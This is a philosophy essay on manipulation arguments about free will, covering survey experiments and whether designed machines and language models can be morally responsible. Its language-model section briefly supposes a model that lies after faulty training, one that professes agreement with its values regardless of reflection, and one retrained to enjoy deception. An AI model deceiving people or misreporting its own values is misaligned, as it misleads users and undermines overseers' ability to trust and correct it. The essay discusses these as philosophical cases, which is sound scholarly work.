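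In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) points out that most compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that a manipulated agent seems unfree, but disagree about which feature of the story makes him seem so. Incompatibilists think readers notice that the agent isn't the ultimate source of what he does, while many compatibilists think readers assume the manipulation has damaged his mind. Thinking harder about the story is unlikely to settle this, because people fill in its details differently and are often wrong about what prompts their own judgements. An experimenter can instead change one detail at a time and see whether people's judgements change.

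A defender of manipulation arguments could say that most people's judgments don't settle questions about responsibility. Sripada thinks that if she stops relying on the reaction to the story, she will probably need a general argument, such as Galen Strawson's, to show that the manipulated agent is unfree. But that argument already applies to everyone, so the story about manipulation adds nothing to it.

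Surveys can't establish whether a common reaction is correct, since people may excuse a manipulated man out of sympathy or confusion. It is also hard to know whether people who call a killer responsible mean that he deserves blame simply for what he did, which philosophers call basic desert. Their answers count against Pereboom only if that is what they mean.

### Bill and Dr Z

In Sripada's story, Bill hates a woman named Mrs White. He sees her jogging in a park, thinks carefully about his desires and values, and kills her. Afterwards he wholeheartedly endorses what he did. Dr Z, a scientist who also hates Mrs White, had planned to take a baby from an orphanage and raise it to want her dead. Half of the 240 participants read that Dr Z raised Bill in this way and that Bill never found out. The others read that a family adopted Bill instead at the last minute, and that he came to hate Mrs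 White by chance.

When Dr Z had raised Bill, 36% of participants agreed that Bill killed Mrs White of his own free will, compared with 91% when another family had raised him. Sripada also asked about two kinds of damage: whether Bill's information was corrupt, because he believed lies about Mrs White or had never learned why killing is wrong, and whether the killing failed to reflect the person he was deep down. Participants who saw either kind of damage tended to deny that he acted freely. In Sripada's statistical model, these two judgments together accounted for 82% of the difference between the versions, and Dr Z's involvement had no significant effect beyond that.

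Sripada then gave another 120 people the Dr Z version with an extra paragraph. It said that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White, wasn't acting on an irresistible impulse, and had hopes and dreams like anyone else. This time 66% said he killed her of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people excuse Bill to the extent that they think his mind is impaired, as compatibilists would predict.

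An incompatibilist might object that untrained readers can't imagine a manipulated man whose mind works normally. Sripada replies that many of them did, and that those who did tended to call Bill free.

The experiments give good reason to think that people often imagine more damage than philosophers intend, but it is less clear that damage explains the whole difference. Sripada measured what people believed about Bill's deeper self but didn't vary it separately, so some participants may have first decided to excuse Bill and then said that the killing wasn't really like him. One of the statements Sripada used to measure this belief also says that Bill killed only because Dr Z wanted him to. A participant could agree with that because Dr Z planned the murder, without believing that Bill's deeper self was gentler. Bjornsson notes in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that critics have also attacked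 the statistical method and predictions of Sripada's related earlier work.

Mele's Ernie and the kind being were designed from the start, whereas Dr Z trained Bill after he was born. Sripada argues that most people don't think of a baby as a blank slate, so they may picture Dr Z's training as covering up the nature Bill was born with. A maker who creates the whole mind has no earlier nature to cover up. Sripada therefore expects that people won't judge an agent like Ernie to be unfree, although these experiments don't test that. His expectation fits Cova's claim that ordinary people's intuitions don't support the zygote argument.

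### When somebody else intended the act

Dr Z both shaped Bill's mind and planned the murder, so it's hard to tell from their case whether the planning matters by itself. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw describe people whose minds nobody has altered. A government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores, which causes a severe shortage. Some hungry workers hear on the government's news channel that a nearby village has food to spare, so they raid it and kill innocent people. In one version, the government planned all this to start a war. In the other, it caused the shortage by accident. The workers face the same shortage in both versions, and participants have no reason to think the workers know about any plan.

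The 78 participants rated how strongly they agreed that the workers should be blamed, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement. Their average rating was 5.32 when the government had caused the shortage by accident and 4.35 when it had planned the raid.

In a second study, with 334 participants, the government always wanted the workers to attack a village called Shaki. The workers' average rating was 3.89 when they attacked Shaki and 4.27 when they attacked a different village. The government's actions and intentions were the same in both cases, and participants blamed the government about equally. They seem to have excused the workers slightly more in the first case only because the government's plan had succeeded.

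When a planner intends for someone to do wrong, people seem to blame that person less because they see the planner as having caused the act. Phillips and Shaw tested another explanation, that people have a fixed amount of blame to give, so that blaming a wicked government leaves less blame for the workers. They tested it with 189 people and then 405, using the original story and three new ones. How badly participants thought the planner had behaved didn't explain why they blamed the other person less, but whether they thought the planner had *made* that person do it helped explain it.

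These results offer some support to philosophers who think that another agent's will matters in itself. The workers who raid the wrong village are a little like Ernie in Kearns's version of the case, where his life doesn't go as Diana planned. But the planner's intention reduced blame without removing it. It is also hard to see why murdering farmers would be less blameworthy because they lived in the village the planner had in mind. Philosophers who rely on this reaction need to explain why we should trust it.

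### Dropping something in the coffee

Murray and Lombrozo (2016), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, studied which parts of manipulation people respond to. They ran seven experiments with 480 participants each, using six stories with the same structure. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast when a businessman sitting across from him jumps up and knocks the table over. Cedric falls, hits his head and dies.

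The versions differ in what made the businessman jump. Sometimes a pigeon drops a nut into his coffee, and sometimes a tourist drops it from the top of a skyscraper, either accidentally or on purpose. In the most extreme version, the tourist wants Cedric dead and drops in a pill that makes the businessman desperate to kill someone. Participants answered questions about moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation on a scale from 1 to 7, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the answers into a single score.

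The businessman's score changed with what the tourist was trying to do. It made no significant difference whether a human being set the businessman off, whether that person acted on purpose, or whether that person foresaw the effect. The figures below are averages over all six stories, for versions in which the person in the businessman's position meant to kill.

| What the tourist does | Businessman's score if the tourist doesn't | Businessman's score if he does |
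|---|---|---|
| Intends the businessman to jump up | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends this to kill Cedric | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only the drug lowered the score below 4, the middle of the scale, and it also reduced the average rating for free will from 5.23 to 2.78. Murray and Lombrozo say that the drug bypasses the businessman's normal ways of reasoning and forming desires. They think this is a problem for manipulation arguments. If the manipulation bypasses these processes, people excuse the agent, but he isn't like an ordinary determined person, whose actions still come from her reasoning. If it doesn't bypass them, the comparison is fairer, but people generally hold the agent responsible.

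Murray and Lombrozo also found that, in some of the experiments, participants held the tourist less responsible if the businessman meant to kill Cedric, even though the businessman acted after the tourist and so can't have influenced what he did. They found a similar pattern in an earlier study by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, in which hijackers make one hostage kill another. People's judgements of the hijackers' responsibility varied with how far the hostage identified with the killing. Some of what looks like an effect of manipulation may therefore arise whenever two people want the same crime. The tourist's behaviour did affect the businessman's score significantly more than vice versa, but only in the experiments that included the drug.

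No version has the pigeon drop the pill, and the tourist who uses the drug also intends the murder, so we can't tell how much bypassing would matter if nobody had intended anything. This is a serious gap, because Pereboom and Mele both have versions of their stories without a manipulator. Other experiments give conflicting answers. Murray and Lombrozo report that Adam Feltz found in 2013 that people excuse an agent significantly less when a brain tumour affects him than when another agent manipulates him. But *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* mentions a then unpublished experiment by Gunnar Bjornsson in which people excused an agent just as much when the cause was an infection as when it was a manipulator.

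The businessman is also more like Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed, than like the kind being. The drug bypassed the businessman's existing way of deciding what to do, but the kind being had no way of deciding before it was made.

### Katie and everyone else

Feltz mainly wanted to test Pereboom's four cases. According to Murray and Lombrozo, he found that judgements of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four. People therefore seem to disagree with Pereboom's claim that nothing relevant changes between the cases. Pereboom could answer that people are often inconsistent, and that his argument is meant to show them where they have gone wrong.

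The cases in the four-case argument do differ in how many people are affected, a difference Latham and Tierney used to defend compatibilism. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* reports an experiment on whether this difference matters to ordinary people. In the experiment's story, a woman called Katie decides to kill Mr Plum, here the victim rather than the killer, and does so. Some participants read that Katie's upbringing determined what she did, and others that the past and the laws of nature did. In each case, some read that this was true of everyone and others that it was true only of Katie.

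When everybody's upbringing determined their actions, 93% of participants said that Katie killed Mr Plum of her own free will. When only Katie's did, 54% said so. In the versions where the past and the laws of nature determined actions, the figures were 78% and 44%. On a scale from 1 to 7, combined ratings of free will and responsibility averaged 5.67 when Katie was like everyone else and 4.83 when she was the exception. It made no significant difference whether her upbringing or the laws of nature determined her action.

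If this is right, Plum seems unfree partly because he is the only victim. Pereboom could rewrite his story so that scientists manipulate everyone, but most people might then say that Plum acted freely, and the argument would lose its starting point.

The experiment has several limits. The researchers recruited 400 people but excluded 127 who skipped questions or failed comprehension checks. To pass, participants had to agree that Katie's upbringing, or the past and the laws of nature, *completely* determined her actions. People who can accept this about an imaginary killer may not be typical. Nobody in the story wanted Katie to kill Mr Plum, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a manipulator's intentions affect people's judgments. Participants who read that upbringing determines what Katie does, but not what anyone else does, may also suspect that something is wrong with her.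 In that case, the result would be further evidence that people excuse agents whose minds they think are damaged.

The kind being may be the only designed agent its neighbour ever meets. The result also implies, strangely, that if its maker released a thousand more, people might be more willing to call its visits free, although nothing about it had changed. A follower of P. F. Strawson, who already makes exceptions for exceptional people, might accept this. Most other philosophers will take it as a sign that the reaction is unreliable.

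Some surveys favour incompatibilists. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports that most of participants' judgements were incompatibilist once the researchers had focused them on the difference between two abilities. Roughly, a determined agent would have acted differently if something beforehand had been different, whereas an undetermined agent could have acted differently even if everything beforehand had been the same. An incompatibilist can say that the researchers helped people notice what determinism involves. A compatibilist may suspect that they led people to demand an ability that nobody normally asks about before blaming someone.

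People's answers to such stories may also reveal little about what they believe in ordinary life. In *Experimental philosophy of actual and counterfactual free will intuitions*, Feltz (2015) measured 106 people's beliefs about free will in the actual world and asked them about an imaginary person whose action was determined. The correlation between the answers was only 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Four more experiments produced similar results.

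### Robots

The stories about Bill, the workers, the businessman and Katie are all about humans. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) reports, citing Astobiza (2024), that the public broadly thinks artificial intelligence doesn't have free will. People may think this because they believe machines feel nothing, understand nothing or have no desires of their own, rather than because somebody designed them.

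Sripada's extra paragraph suggests how strong such assumptions can be. To convince readers that Bill was like anyone else, it described him as not being a robot who simply does what others instruct. If people take "robot" to mean something that obeys blindly, they will excuse a robot for much the same reason they excuse the businessman, whatever they think about design. Some of Murray and Lombrozo's stories include robots, but those robots set events in motion without intending anything, so people's answers about them are little evidence of how they would judge a machine that weighs reasons.

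A fair test of whether design affects blame would describe two machines with the same abilities and character, differing only in whether an engineer chose their values or the values arose without anyone choosing them. If people blamed the designed machine less, we could be more confident that its origin was the reason.

### Determinism, intention or damage?

People excuse an agent most readily when they think that manipulation has damaged or bypassed his mind. This favours a soft-line reply about Bill as most people imagine him, and about the businessman who drank the drug, because both seem to lack something that ordinary causally determined people have. But Sripada more or less carried out the rewriting that McKenna warned about when he told readers that Bill understood right and wrong. About two thirds of them then gave the hard-line verdict that Bill acted freely, though the third who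 didn't are too many to put down to carelessness.

Another agent's intention has a smaller effect. In Phillips and Shaw's studies and in the versions of the coffee story without the drug, it lowered ratings of responsibility by about a third of a point to one point. This isn't enough to support Deery and Nahmias's view, because they claim more than that Manny is a little less responsible than Danny.

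The evidence that people react to determinism itself is the most fragile, because it depends heavily on how researchers describe determinism. Murray and Lombrozo cite several studies in which most people say that agents in a deterministic universe can be free and responsible, but the study of the two abilities to do otherwise supports the opposite conclusion. These mixed results are a problem for any manipulation argument that starts from a reaction everybody is supposed to share. They don't show that compatibilism is true, since most people could be mistaken.

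These findings suggest that people would be fairly willing to hold the kind being responsible. Its maker didn't damage a mind or bypass any existing reasoning. She wanted it to be kind, but she didn't plan the visit to the neighbour, and people excuse an agent less when his act departs even slightly from somebody's plan. The prediction in her notebook probably wouldn't matter much either, because according to Murray and Lombrozo, an experiment by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter showed that people distinguish perfect prediction from manipulation. However, the being is unique, and people were less willing to call Katie free when she was unique. Katie, Bill, the workers and the businessman also kill somebody, and people may excuse a killer partly because they are reluctant to see a victim of manipulation punished. That reluctance wouldn't stop the neighbour from thanking the being for its company.

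## Does being engineered stop a machine from being responsible?

Suppose the kind being turns out to be a robot. Many people would then deny that it was responsible for visiting the neighbour, usually because they think it lacks something, such as feelings or the ability to reflect on its own desires. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä see a weakness in this strategy. Roboticists can reply that they will build any capacity a critic names into the next robot, and they have said this about nearly every capacity philosophers have listed.

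Hakli and Mäkelä suppose, for the sake of argument, that engineers have built a robot with consciousness and emotions, which can examine its values, keep the ones it thinks reasons support best, and understand the consequences of what it does. They still think the robot might not be responsible for anything, because responsibility also depends on how it got these capacities.

### Why learning might not help

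Their model is Mele's Beth, whom brainwashers gave her colleague Ann's values. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's mind is closer to what the brainwashers did than to the way people normally acquire their characters. The robot had no earlier values for anyone to destroy, but Mele's devil, who creates an agent with values it can't shed, shows that this needn't matter. Their argument has five steps:

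1. Nobody is morally responsible without being autonomous, at least to some extent.
2. A value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent can't shed it and did not arrange to be stuck with it.
3. A robot needs some objective before it can do anything, including learn.
4. Its engineers install that objective before it has any control over its own mind, and it can't shed the objective afterwards.
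5. The objective is therefore not authentically the robot's own, which undermines its responsibility for whatever it does because of that objective.

Suppose engineers reward a care robot for keeping its clients content. It learns for itself to joke with one client and stay quiet with another, and after a few years the engineers can no longer predict what it will do. But it picked up each habit because the habit served an objective it already had. On this argument, the robot's unpredictability doesn't make it responsible.

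But babies also start with concerns they neither chose nor could give up. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that they don't object to determinism as such, and that responsibility depends on the kind of process that determined an agent's character. But they can't appeal to the difference between engineers and evolution, because they accept Mele's view that a compulsion need not come from an agent.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks Hakli and Mäkelä's reply addresses the wrong critics. Many who reject their conclusion are already compatibilists. These critics object that any condition strict enough to exclude every designed machine will exclude people too. To answer them, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to find a relevant difference between a machine's history and a person's, not just say that some determined agents are autonomous.

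One difference between people and engineered machines might be that people can change. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed he grows uncomfortable, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot doing this. Perhaps we can't imagine it of present-day factory robots. But Hakli and Mäkelä have already granted their robot the ability to examine its values and adopt better ones, so it could presumably give up many of its old ones.

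The mercenary presumably grew uncomfortable because he had some concern for his victims that his father hadn't managed to train out of him. If that concern was innate and he couldn't have shed it, his reform came from a value that was not authentically his, and by the reasoning of the fifth step we should hesitate to credit him for it. Most of us would credit him anyway. It seems to be enough that he could use some of his values to criticise the others.

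Another problem with the fourth step is that Hakli and Mäkelä treat a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour, as something the robot wants. That may describe some machines well. But engineers often use rewards only during training, to decide how to adjust the system, and the finished system runs without calculating any reward. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few people make that their aim. The care robot might likewise end up caring about its clients, or about something its engineers never thought of, and not about the reward. Its engineers would still have caused it to have those values. But the fact that every learner has to start somewhere wouldn't by itself show whether the robot could shed them, because that would depend on how it worked.

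Hakli and Mäkelä present their argument fairly modestly, as a diagnosis of the common intuition that robots aren't moral agents. Their *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) goes a little further. Some philosophers have suggested that a person and a machine working together could form a "hybrid agent", with the machine partly responsible for what the pair did. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either.

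### Design as covert manipulation

The computer scientist Simon Courtenage argued in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2023 that design works like secret manipulation. He begins with the example of a chemical company that knowingly poisons a river. We hold the company responsible because it controlled what it did, acted for a purpose and knew that it would cause harm. A sufficiently intelligent machine seems to meet these conditions much as a company does, because it can rank its options, represent a goal and use a description of harm supplied by its makers.

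Courtenage thinks that machines nevertheless fail the control condition. Suppose a man wants Zoe to suffer, and secretly blocks everything Yusuf might do except various ways of harming her. Yusuf can still be responsible if he harms her because he wants to. But if the man instead tampers with Yusuf's mind so that Yusuf can't conceive of doing anything except harming her, Yusuf isn't responsible, even though he is doing what he wants.

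Courtenage thinks a design is like the tampering. People build a machine to achieve some goal, and to be sure that it will, they have to settle what it will want, how it will choose and which options it will have. He doesn't think the machine can escape this by rewriting its own program, because it would decide what to change by standards that came from the original program. He doesn't think randomness would help either. A woman who throws a die to decide whether to harm someone is responsible because she chose to rely on the die, but a machine that uses random numbers does so because it was designed to.

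Companies also have designs, such as founding documents and rules for making decisions. Courtenage thinks they can still be responsible because they consist of people, who can rewrite the documents for their own reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä, by contrast, think it would be unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members created it for their own purposes and still control everything it does. They admit that a robot is different, since at some point it begins to act without anyone continuously controlling it.

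Courtenage's point about a machine that rewrites itself also applies to people. A company's board members judge its rules by values they got from their parents and teachers. This is Galen Strawson's regress again. If the regress doesn't prevent the board members from being free, it can't be what prevents the machine from being free.

Courtenage's own answer is that influence comes in degrees. Following the philosopher Garnett, he holds that a person can be free enough to be responsible if other people's influence on her is weak enough. He concedes that a machine might also be free enough if its design constrains it little enough. His example is a robot whose makers give it only a general definition of happiness and the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and let it learn the rest from happy people.

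This is an important concession, but Courtenage doesn't say how weak a design would have to be or how to measure its strength. I doubt that vagueness is the right measure. The happy robot might be unable to ask whether happiness is always worth having, and then it would struggle when a client wanted an unwelcome truth. A robot whose makers gave it many detailed values, each of which it could question in light of the others, would have a stronger design in one sense but be much better at thinking for itself.

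Other critics of design object to the designer's attitude. Musiał's *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* (2024) discusses the charge that people who design artificial servants are manipulative, even if the servants end up autonomous and unharmed. Musiał extends the charge to anyone who intentionally designs an artificial person because, as Gudmunsen quotes him, such designers cannot respect their creations' rational capacities. If he is right, the maker of the kind being may have acted objectionably, but the neighbour still wouldn't know whether the being can be morally responsible for its visit.

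### What the replies allow engineers to build

Gudmunsen thinks that design often undermines responsibility but doesn't have to. On his definition, someone designs a system if she intentionally creates or modifies material so that the system has a function. Evolution doesn't design anyone in this sense, because it isn't an agent. A doctor who alters one gene in an embryo to protect the future child from cancer doesn't design the child either, because resistance to cancer explains very little of what people do. Dogs are a borderline case, since breeders have shaped so much of their behaviour. Anyone who builds a robot from scratch has clearly designed it.

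Philosophers who take a hard line on the designed people in thought experiments, such as Mele's Ernie and the Plum whom scientists programmed at the start of his life, accept that these people can be responsible. They have the least trouble with machines. Frankfurt saw no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. Gary Watson, another compatibilist, argued that if a designed agent isn't responsible, it must be because its designer left out something that responsible agents need. On this view, an engineer could use any method to build a responsible machine, provided that the finished machine has the right kind of mind.

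Fischer takes the same view of people whom scientists program at the beginning, but not of people whose ways of reasoning scientists override later. According to Gudmunsen, Mele likewise expects compatibilists to say that Ernie is free and responsible. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele's theory. They could reply that Ernie's unsheddable values play no part in what he does, whereas a robot's basic objective guides everything it does. But then they would be objecting to objectives that an agent can't shed, and engineers could try to build a robot without them.

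Gudmunsen wants a soft-line reply that covers both Ernie and machines. He starts from Deery and Nahmias's view that someone is responsible only if his own decision-making is the source of his act, meaning the cause most strongly linked to it. He agrees with Tierney and Glick that this view can excuse the wrong people. If an inattentive driver hits a pothole and crashes, the pothole might be more strongly linked to the crash than anything the driver did, but we would still blame the driver. Gudmunsen concludes that a source outside the person can remove his responsibility only if it is another agent's action.

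Robyn Repko Waller had already argued that someone deserves less praise or blame for an act if another agent intended him to do it and successfully intervened to bring it about, unless he arranged this himself. Gudmunsen objects that the intention is unnecessary. Suppose Diana can't implant Ernie's zygote in his mother, Mary, without also causing Mary to acquire a new value and act on it twenty years later. Diana knows this will happen but isn't aiming at it. Gudmunsen thinks she still manipulates Mary. On his own condition, someone is not responsible for an act if another agent's action is its source, whether or not that agent intended the act.

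He has since argued that every mainstream theory of responsibility allows a designed agent to be responsible, although some make such an agent much harder to build. The limits below follow from his description of the replies.

| Reply | When a designed machine could be responsible | What its makers must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Watson | It has the right kind of mind now | Leaving out a capacity that responsible agents need |
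| Fischer | It reasons in ways that are its own, even if its makers gave it those ways at the start | Overriding them later with different ones |
| Deery and Nahmias | Its own decisions are the source of its acts | Planning its acts so effectively that the plan becomes their source |
| Waller | Nobody else intended the act and brought it about | Aiming at particular acts and securing them |
| Gudmunsen | No other agent's action is the source of most of what it does | Being the source of most of its acts, even by accident |

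The last two rows can lead to opposite verdicts when an engineer makes a mistake. Suppose she accidentally gives the care robot a cruel streak, and it torments a client. Waller's condition doesn't excuse the robot, because nobody intended this. Gudmunsen would excuse it if the engineer's mistake was the source of the cruelty.

Waller's condition also depends on how we describe an act. The kind being's maker never intended it to visit this neighbour on that evening, but she did intend it to comfort lonely people, and the visit did that. If the broader description counts, the being deserves less credit for nearly everything its maker hoped it would do. If only the narrower one counts, engineers can easily meet the condition by building machines with general values and not predicting their particular acts.

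Gudmunsen's limit is the hardest to respect. He thinks people are protected partly by evolved desires, such as a taste for sugar and salt, which no agent gave them and any would-be manipulator has to overcome. Almost all machines lack this protection. He therefore recommends letting artificial agents evolve in simulated environments, so that their makers don't determine what they come to value.

Gudmunsen's view has an odd consequence. If an engineer picked a robot's values by lottery, chance, not the engineer, would be the source of what it did, and the robot could be responsible. If she spent years teaching it to weigh reasons, and her teaching explained most of its conduct, Gudmunsen might have to excuse the robot. He can reply that good teaching makes the robot's own reasoning the source of its acts. That seems right, but it implies that a machine can be responsible because it reasons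 well, and such a machine doesn't obviously need to have evolved.

### Training a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a good test of these views because developers train them in stages and publish some of their aims. Whether a language model meets the other requirements for moral agency is a separate question. We will assume here that it does, as Hakli and Mäkelä assume about their robot, and consider only its history.

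In the first stage, the developer collects a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and trains a network to predict how each passage continues. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the network so that it would have predicted better. To predict both letters of condolence and fraudulent emails, the model has to learn how kind people and swindlers write.

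Nobody quite chose the values in this training text. The developer decided what to include and perhaps removed the worst of it, but did not write most of it, and hardly any of the writers meant to influence a machine. The model couldn't assess the text before learning from it, because it had no standards to judge it by. At the end of this stage it can write as a saint or a swindler, so it may not have values of its own. The developer can still change the model a great deal, and does so in the next stage of training.

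In the second stage, the developer trains the model towards a particular character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its model, Claude, to have. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the document's principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses, so the company doesn't rely only on human feedback. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* adds that Claude also uses the document to produce material that can help train future versions, such as rankings of possible responses and responses that fit the document's values.

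Here the developer clearly chose the values. The model takes part in its own training by revising its answers to fit the principles, but nothing in these descriptions suggests that it can use its own judgement to change the principles. Courtenage would say that the model is still working within its design. If it came to doubt a principle, further training on that principle would tend to remove the doubt, unless the developer noticed the doubt and thought it was reasonable.

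Anthropic, however, says it wants more than obedience. A spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways, so that they can apply broad principles to new situations. If training achieves this, a model could use one principle to question how it had been applying another, much as the kind being did when it noticed that its visits were making people dependent. That ability matters for McKenna's condition, which requires an opportunity to shape one's own values, and for anyone who thinks the mercenary deserved credit for reforming.

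These statements describe what the company is trying to do and don't show that it has succeeded. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. A developer can fail to control a system without making it free, as Mackie's mechanic can with his machine, so this unreliability doesn't show that the design leaves the model free. If the model lies because the training went wrong, we would still need to know whether it could recognise the reasons against lying.

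We can't find out by asking the model whether it agrees with its values. When Anthropic announced the document, it said it wanted future models to be able to look back on it as an honest and sincere attempt to explain why the company shapes Claude as it does. A later model might well say it sees the document this way, but if its training included responses that fit the document, we should expect it to say so whether or not it had considered the matter properly. Beth also endorsed her new values after careful reflection. If the model could find a real flaw in one of its principles and respond sensibly, that would be better evidence.

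In the third stage, people use the finished model. A user may persuade it of something, but ordinary conversations don't alter the trained network, so the next conversation usually starts from the same dispositions. Some systems keep notes between conversations, which can change what they do, but the model still interprets those notes with the character that training gave it. The developer can retrain or replace the model. The first aim in Anthropic's summary of the document is that models should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development, so a model that turned out as the company hopes would not resist being retrained or replaced.

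On Frankfurt's view, this history is irrelevant. On Fischer's, it matters whether the second stage finishes making an agent or overrides one that already existed. It seems to finish making one if the first stage produced only a mimic of many voices. The answer is less clear when a developer trains a model with a settled character to have a different one.

Deery and Nahmias would ask whether the developer is the source of what the model does. Suppose a widow asks the model whether her husband could have felt pain as he was dying, and it answers gently but truthfully. The developer didn't foresee this conversation. The wording of the answer depends much more on how the model understood her question than on anyone's plan, so the case seems similar to the kind being's visit.

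The case is different for the model's general honesty. Diana made sure Manny would steal by planning for anything that might interfere. A developer can't see into the future, but it can test the model and, if the model is becoming less honest, train it again until it improves. The kind being's maker did nothing like this after she let it go. So the more closely a developer watches and corrects a model, the stronger the case that the developer is the source of the model's general traits, even if the model is the source of particular answers.

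### How far training resembles an upbringing

A developer might reply that parents also shape a child's character on purpose. A child doesn't choose her first language or the stories she hears, and her parents praise and correct her long before she can judge whether they are right. A girl raised to be honest had no more say in her upbringing than a language model has in its training. If her parents' intentions don't stop her from being responsible at twenty, a developer's intentions alone can't stop a machine from being responsible.

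But parents start with a child who already wants things and may be stubborn or shy, and they have to work with a temperament that nobody selected. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Gudmunsen discusses, thought that people can see themselves as authoring their own lives only if they have grown in this natural way, so he opposed genetically engineering children. A language model has no temperament before training, but the first stage gives it habits of thought from millions of writers, and in the second stage the developer has to work with or against these habits. None of the writers is the source of the model's later acts, so even on Gudmunsen's condition the first stage may provide a little of the protection that evolution gives people.

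Parents also have to deal with a child who argues back while they are still raising her. She can refuse to apologise, point out that her father told the same sort of lie last week, and sometimes change the household rules. She learns what her values lead to when a friend stops speaking to her or forgives her. A model can object to a principle too, but its objection changes its training only if the developer chooses to act on it. On McKenna's view, this is a serious difference. A developer could reduce it by taking the model's objections seriously and letting the model change in response to what it learns after release.

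Developers differ from parents most clearly once the upbringing is over. A developer can return a model to an earlier stage and train it again, or make several copies and keep the one it likes best. Parents can't do either with a daughter of thirty. The model could still be responsible despite the developer's power. An agent acts on her own reasons when someone could interfere but doesn't. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, Joe acts on his own reasons in this way when he pushes a child off a pier. If Kleingeld is right about what Kant meant by freedom, a being whose master can rewrite its mind at any time is unfree even while the master leaves it alone. But someone can lack this kind of freedom and still be responsible, as a slave can be for telling a lie.

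The developer's power to retrain a model would matter if the developer used it. Suppose a model had spent years testing its values against experience and had become responsible for some of them, and a developer then trained it overnight to enjoy deceiving people. If the model could no longer bring itself to tell the truth, it would be in much the same position as the nice woman in Mele's example, whom brainwashers turned into a killer, and his principle would excuse its lies.

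## What else would a machine need in order to be a moral agent?

Mele's principle can excuse a model's lies only if the model could otherwise be blamed for them. A broken clock, for example, needs no excuse for showing the wrong time because it can't be blamed for anything. Even if nothing in a machine's history counted against holding it responsible, it would still need certain capacities to be a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about which capacities it would need and whether engineers could ever build them.

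### List's three conditions for free will

The philosopher Christian List thinks that a machine has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states that work like beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities, meaning that there is more than one thing it could do.
3. It has causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

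List would test for these by asking whether we have good reason to explain the machine's behaviour in terms of them. Suppose a care robot goes to a cupboard and brings a client a blanket. We can say that it wants her to be comfortable and believes she is cold. An engineer could in theory describe every operation in its circuits instead, but the description would be enormous, and we wouldn't learn from it what the robot would have done if the blanket had been in the wash. When goals and beliefs explain behaviour so much better than the alternatives do, List takes this as evidence that they are real, much as the success of theories of gravity is evidence for gravity.

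Language models raise a problem for the first condition. They may answer the same question differently when a user rewords it, which suggests that they have no settled beliefs. Following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, List replies that an accurate picture of the world could help a model predict text, so whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. He also cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models represent where places are and when events happened, and that these representations persist when the wording changes.

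The second condition is more controversial. When we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping, we assume that stopping was an option. But a computer running a deterministic program seems to have only one option at any moment. List answers that this depends on how we describe it. If we fix the state of every circuit, only one next step is possible. If we fix only the robot's goals and beliefs, several may be possible, and he thinks this description is the one that matters for agency. An incompatibilist will suspect that the extra options appear only because the description leaves things out. A coin in the air could land either way if all we know is that someone tossed it, but the coin has no choice. List can reply that a coin has no goals and so fails the first condition, but that doesn't show that the robot's options are any more real than the coin's.

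List also disagrees with Dennett about Luther. He thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by giving up values he wasn't prepared to give up. By that standard, a robot too kind to be cruel may still have the option of being cruel.

Causal control is the easiest condition to test. The robot's belief that the client was cold made the difference if the robot would have left the blanket in the cupboard without that belief, and would still have brought her one if the circumstances had been slightly different, for example if the blanket had been on a chair.

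A chess computer seems to meet all three conditions, since it ranks the legal moves and picks the best. List denies that it has free will, because we can describe it equally well as a rule that turns each position into the next one, without mentioning choice. He says much the same about a thermostat. But if engineers later found an equally simple description of the care robot, it would be odd to say that the robot had just lost its free will. List would presumably say that it had never had any, because for him a good explanation is only evidence of a capacity.

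Even a machine that met all three conditions might not be a moral agent. List thinks that great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. According to Gogoshin's (2021) summary of List's earlier work in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, a responsible agent must be able to judge its options morally and respond correctly to those judgements, get the information they depend on, and control which option it takes. A company can meet the first requirement by having an ethics committee, and List saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have an equivalent.

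Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University, used List's conditions in 2025 to argue that some machines already have what he calls functional free will. His examples are Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. Voyager sets itself tasks, writes code to carry them out and revises the code when it fails. Martela thinks we can't explain what it does without supposing that it has goals, faces options and acts on its intentions. He distinguishes functional free will from physical free will, which would require intentions to alter chains of physical causes. List avoids the distinction because it makes functional free will sound inferior.

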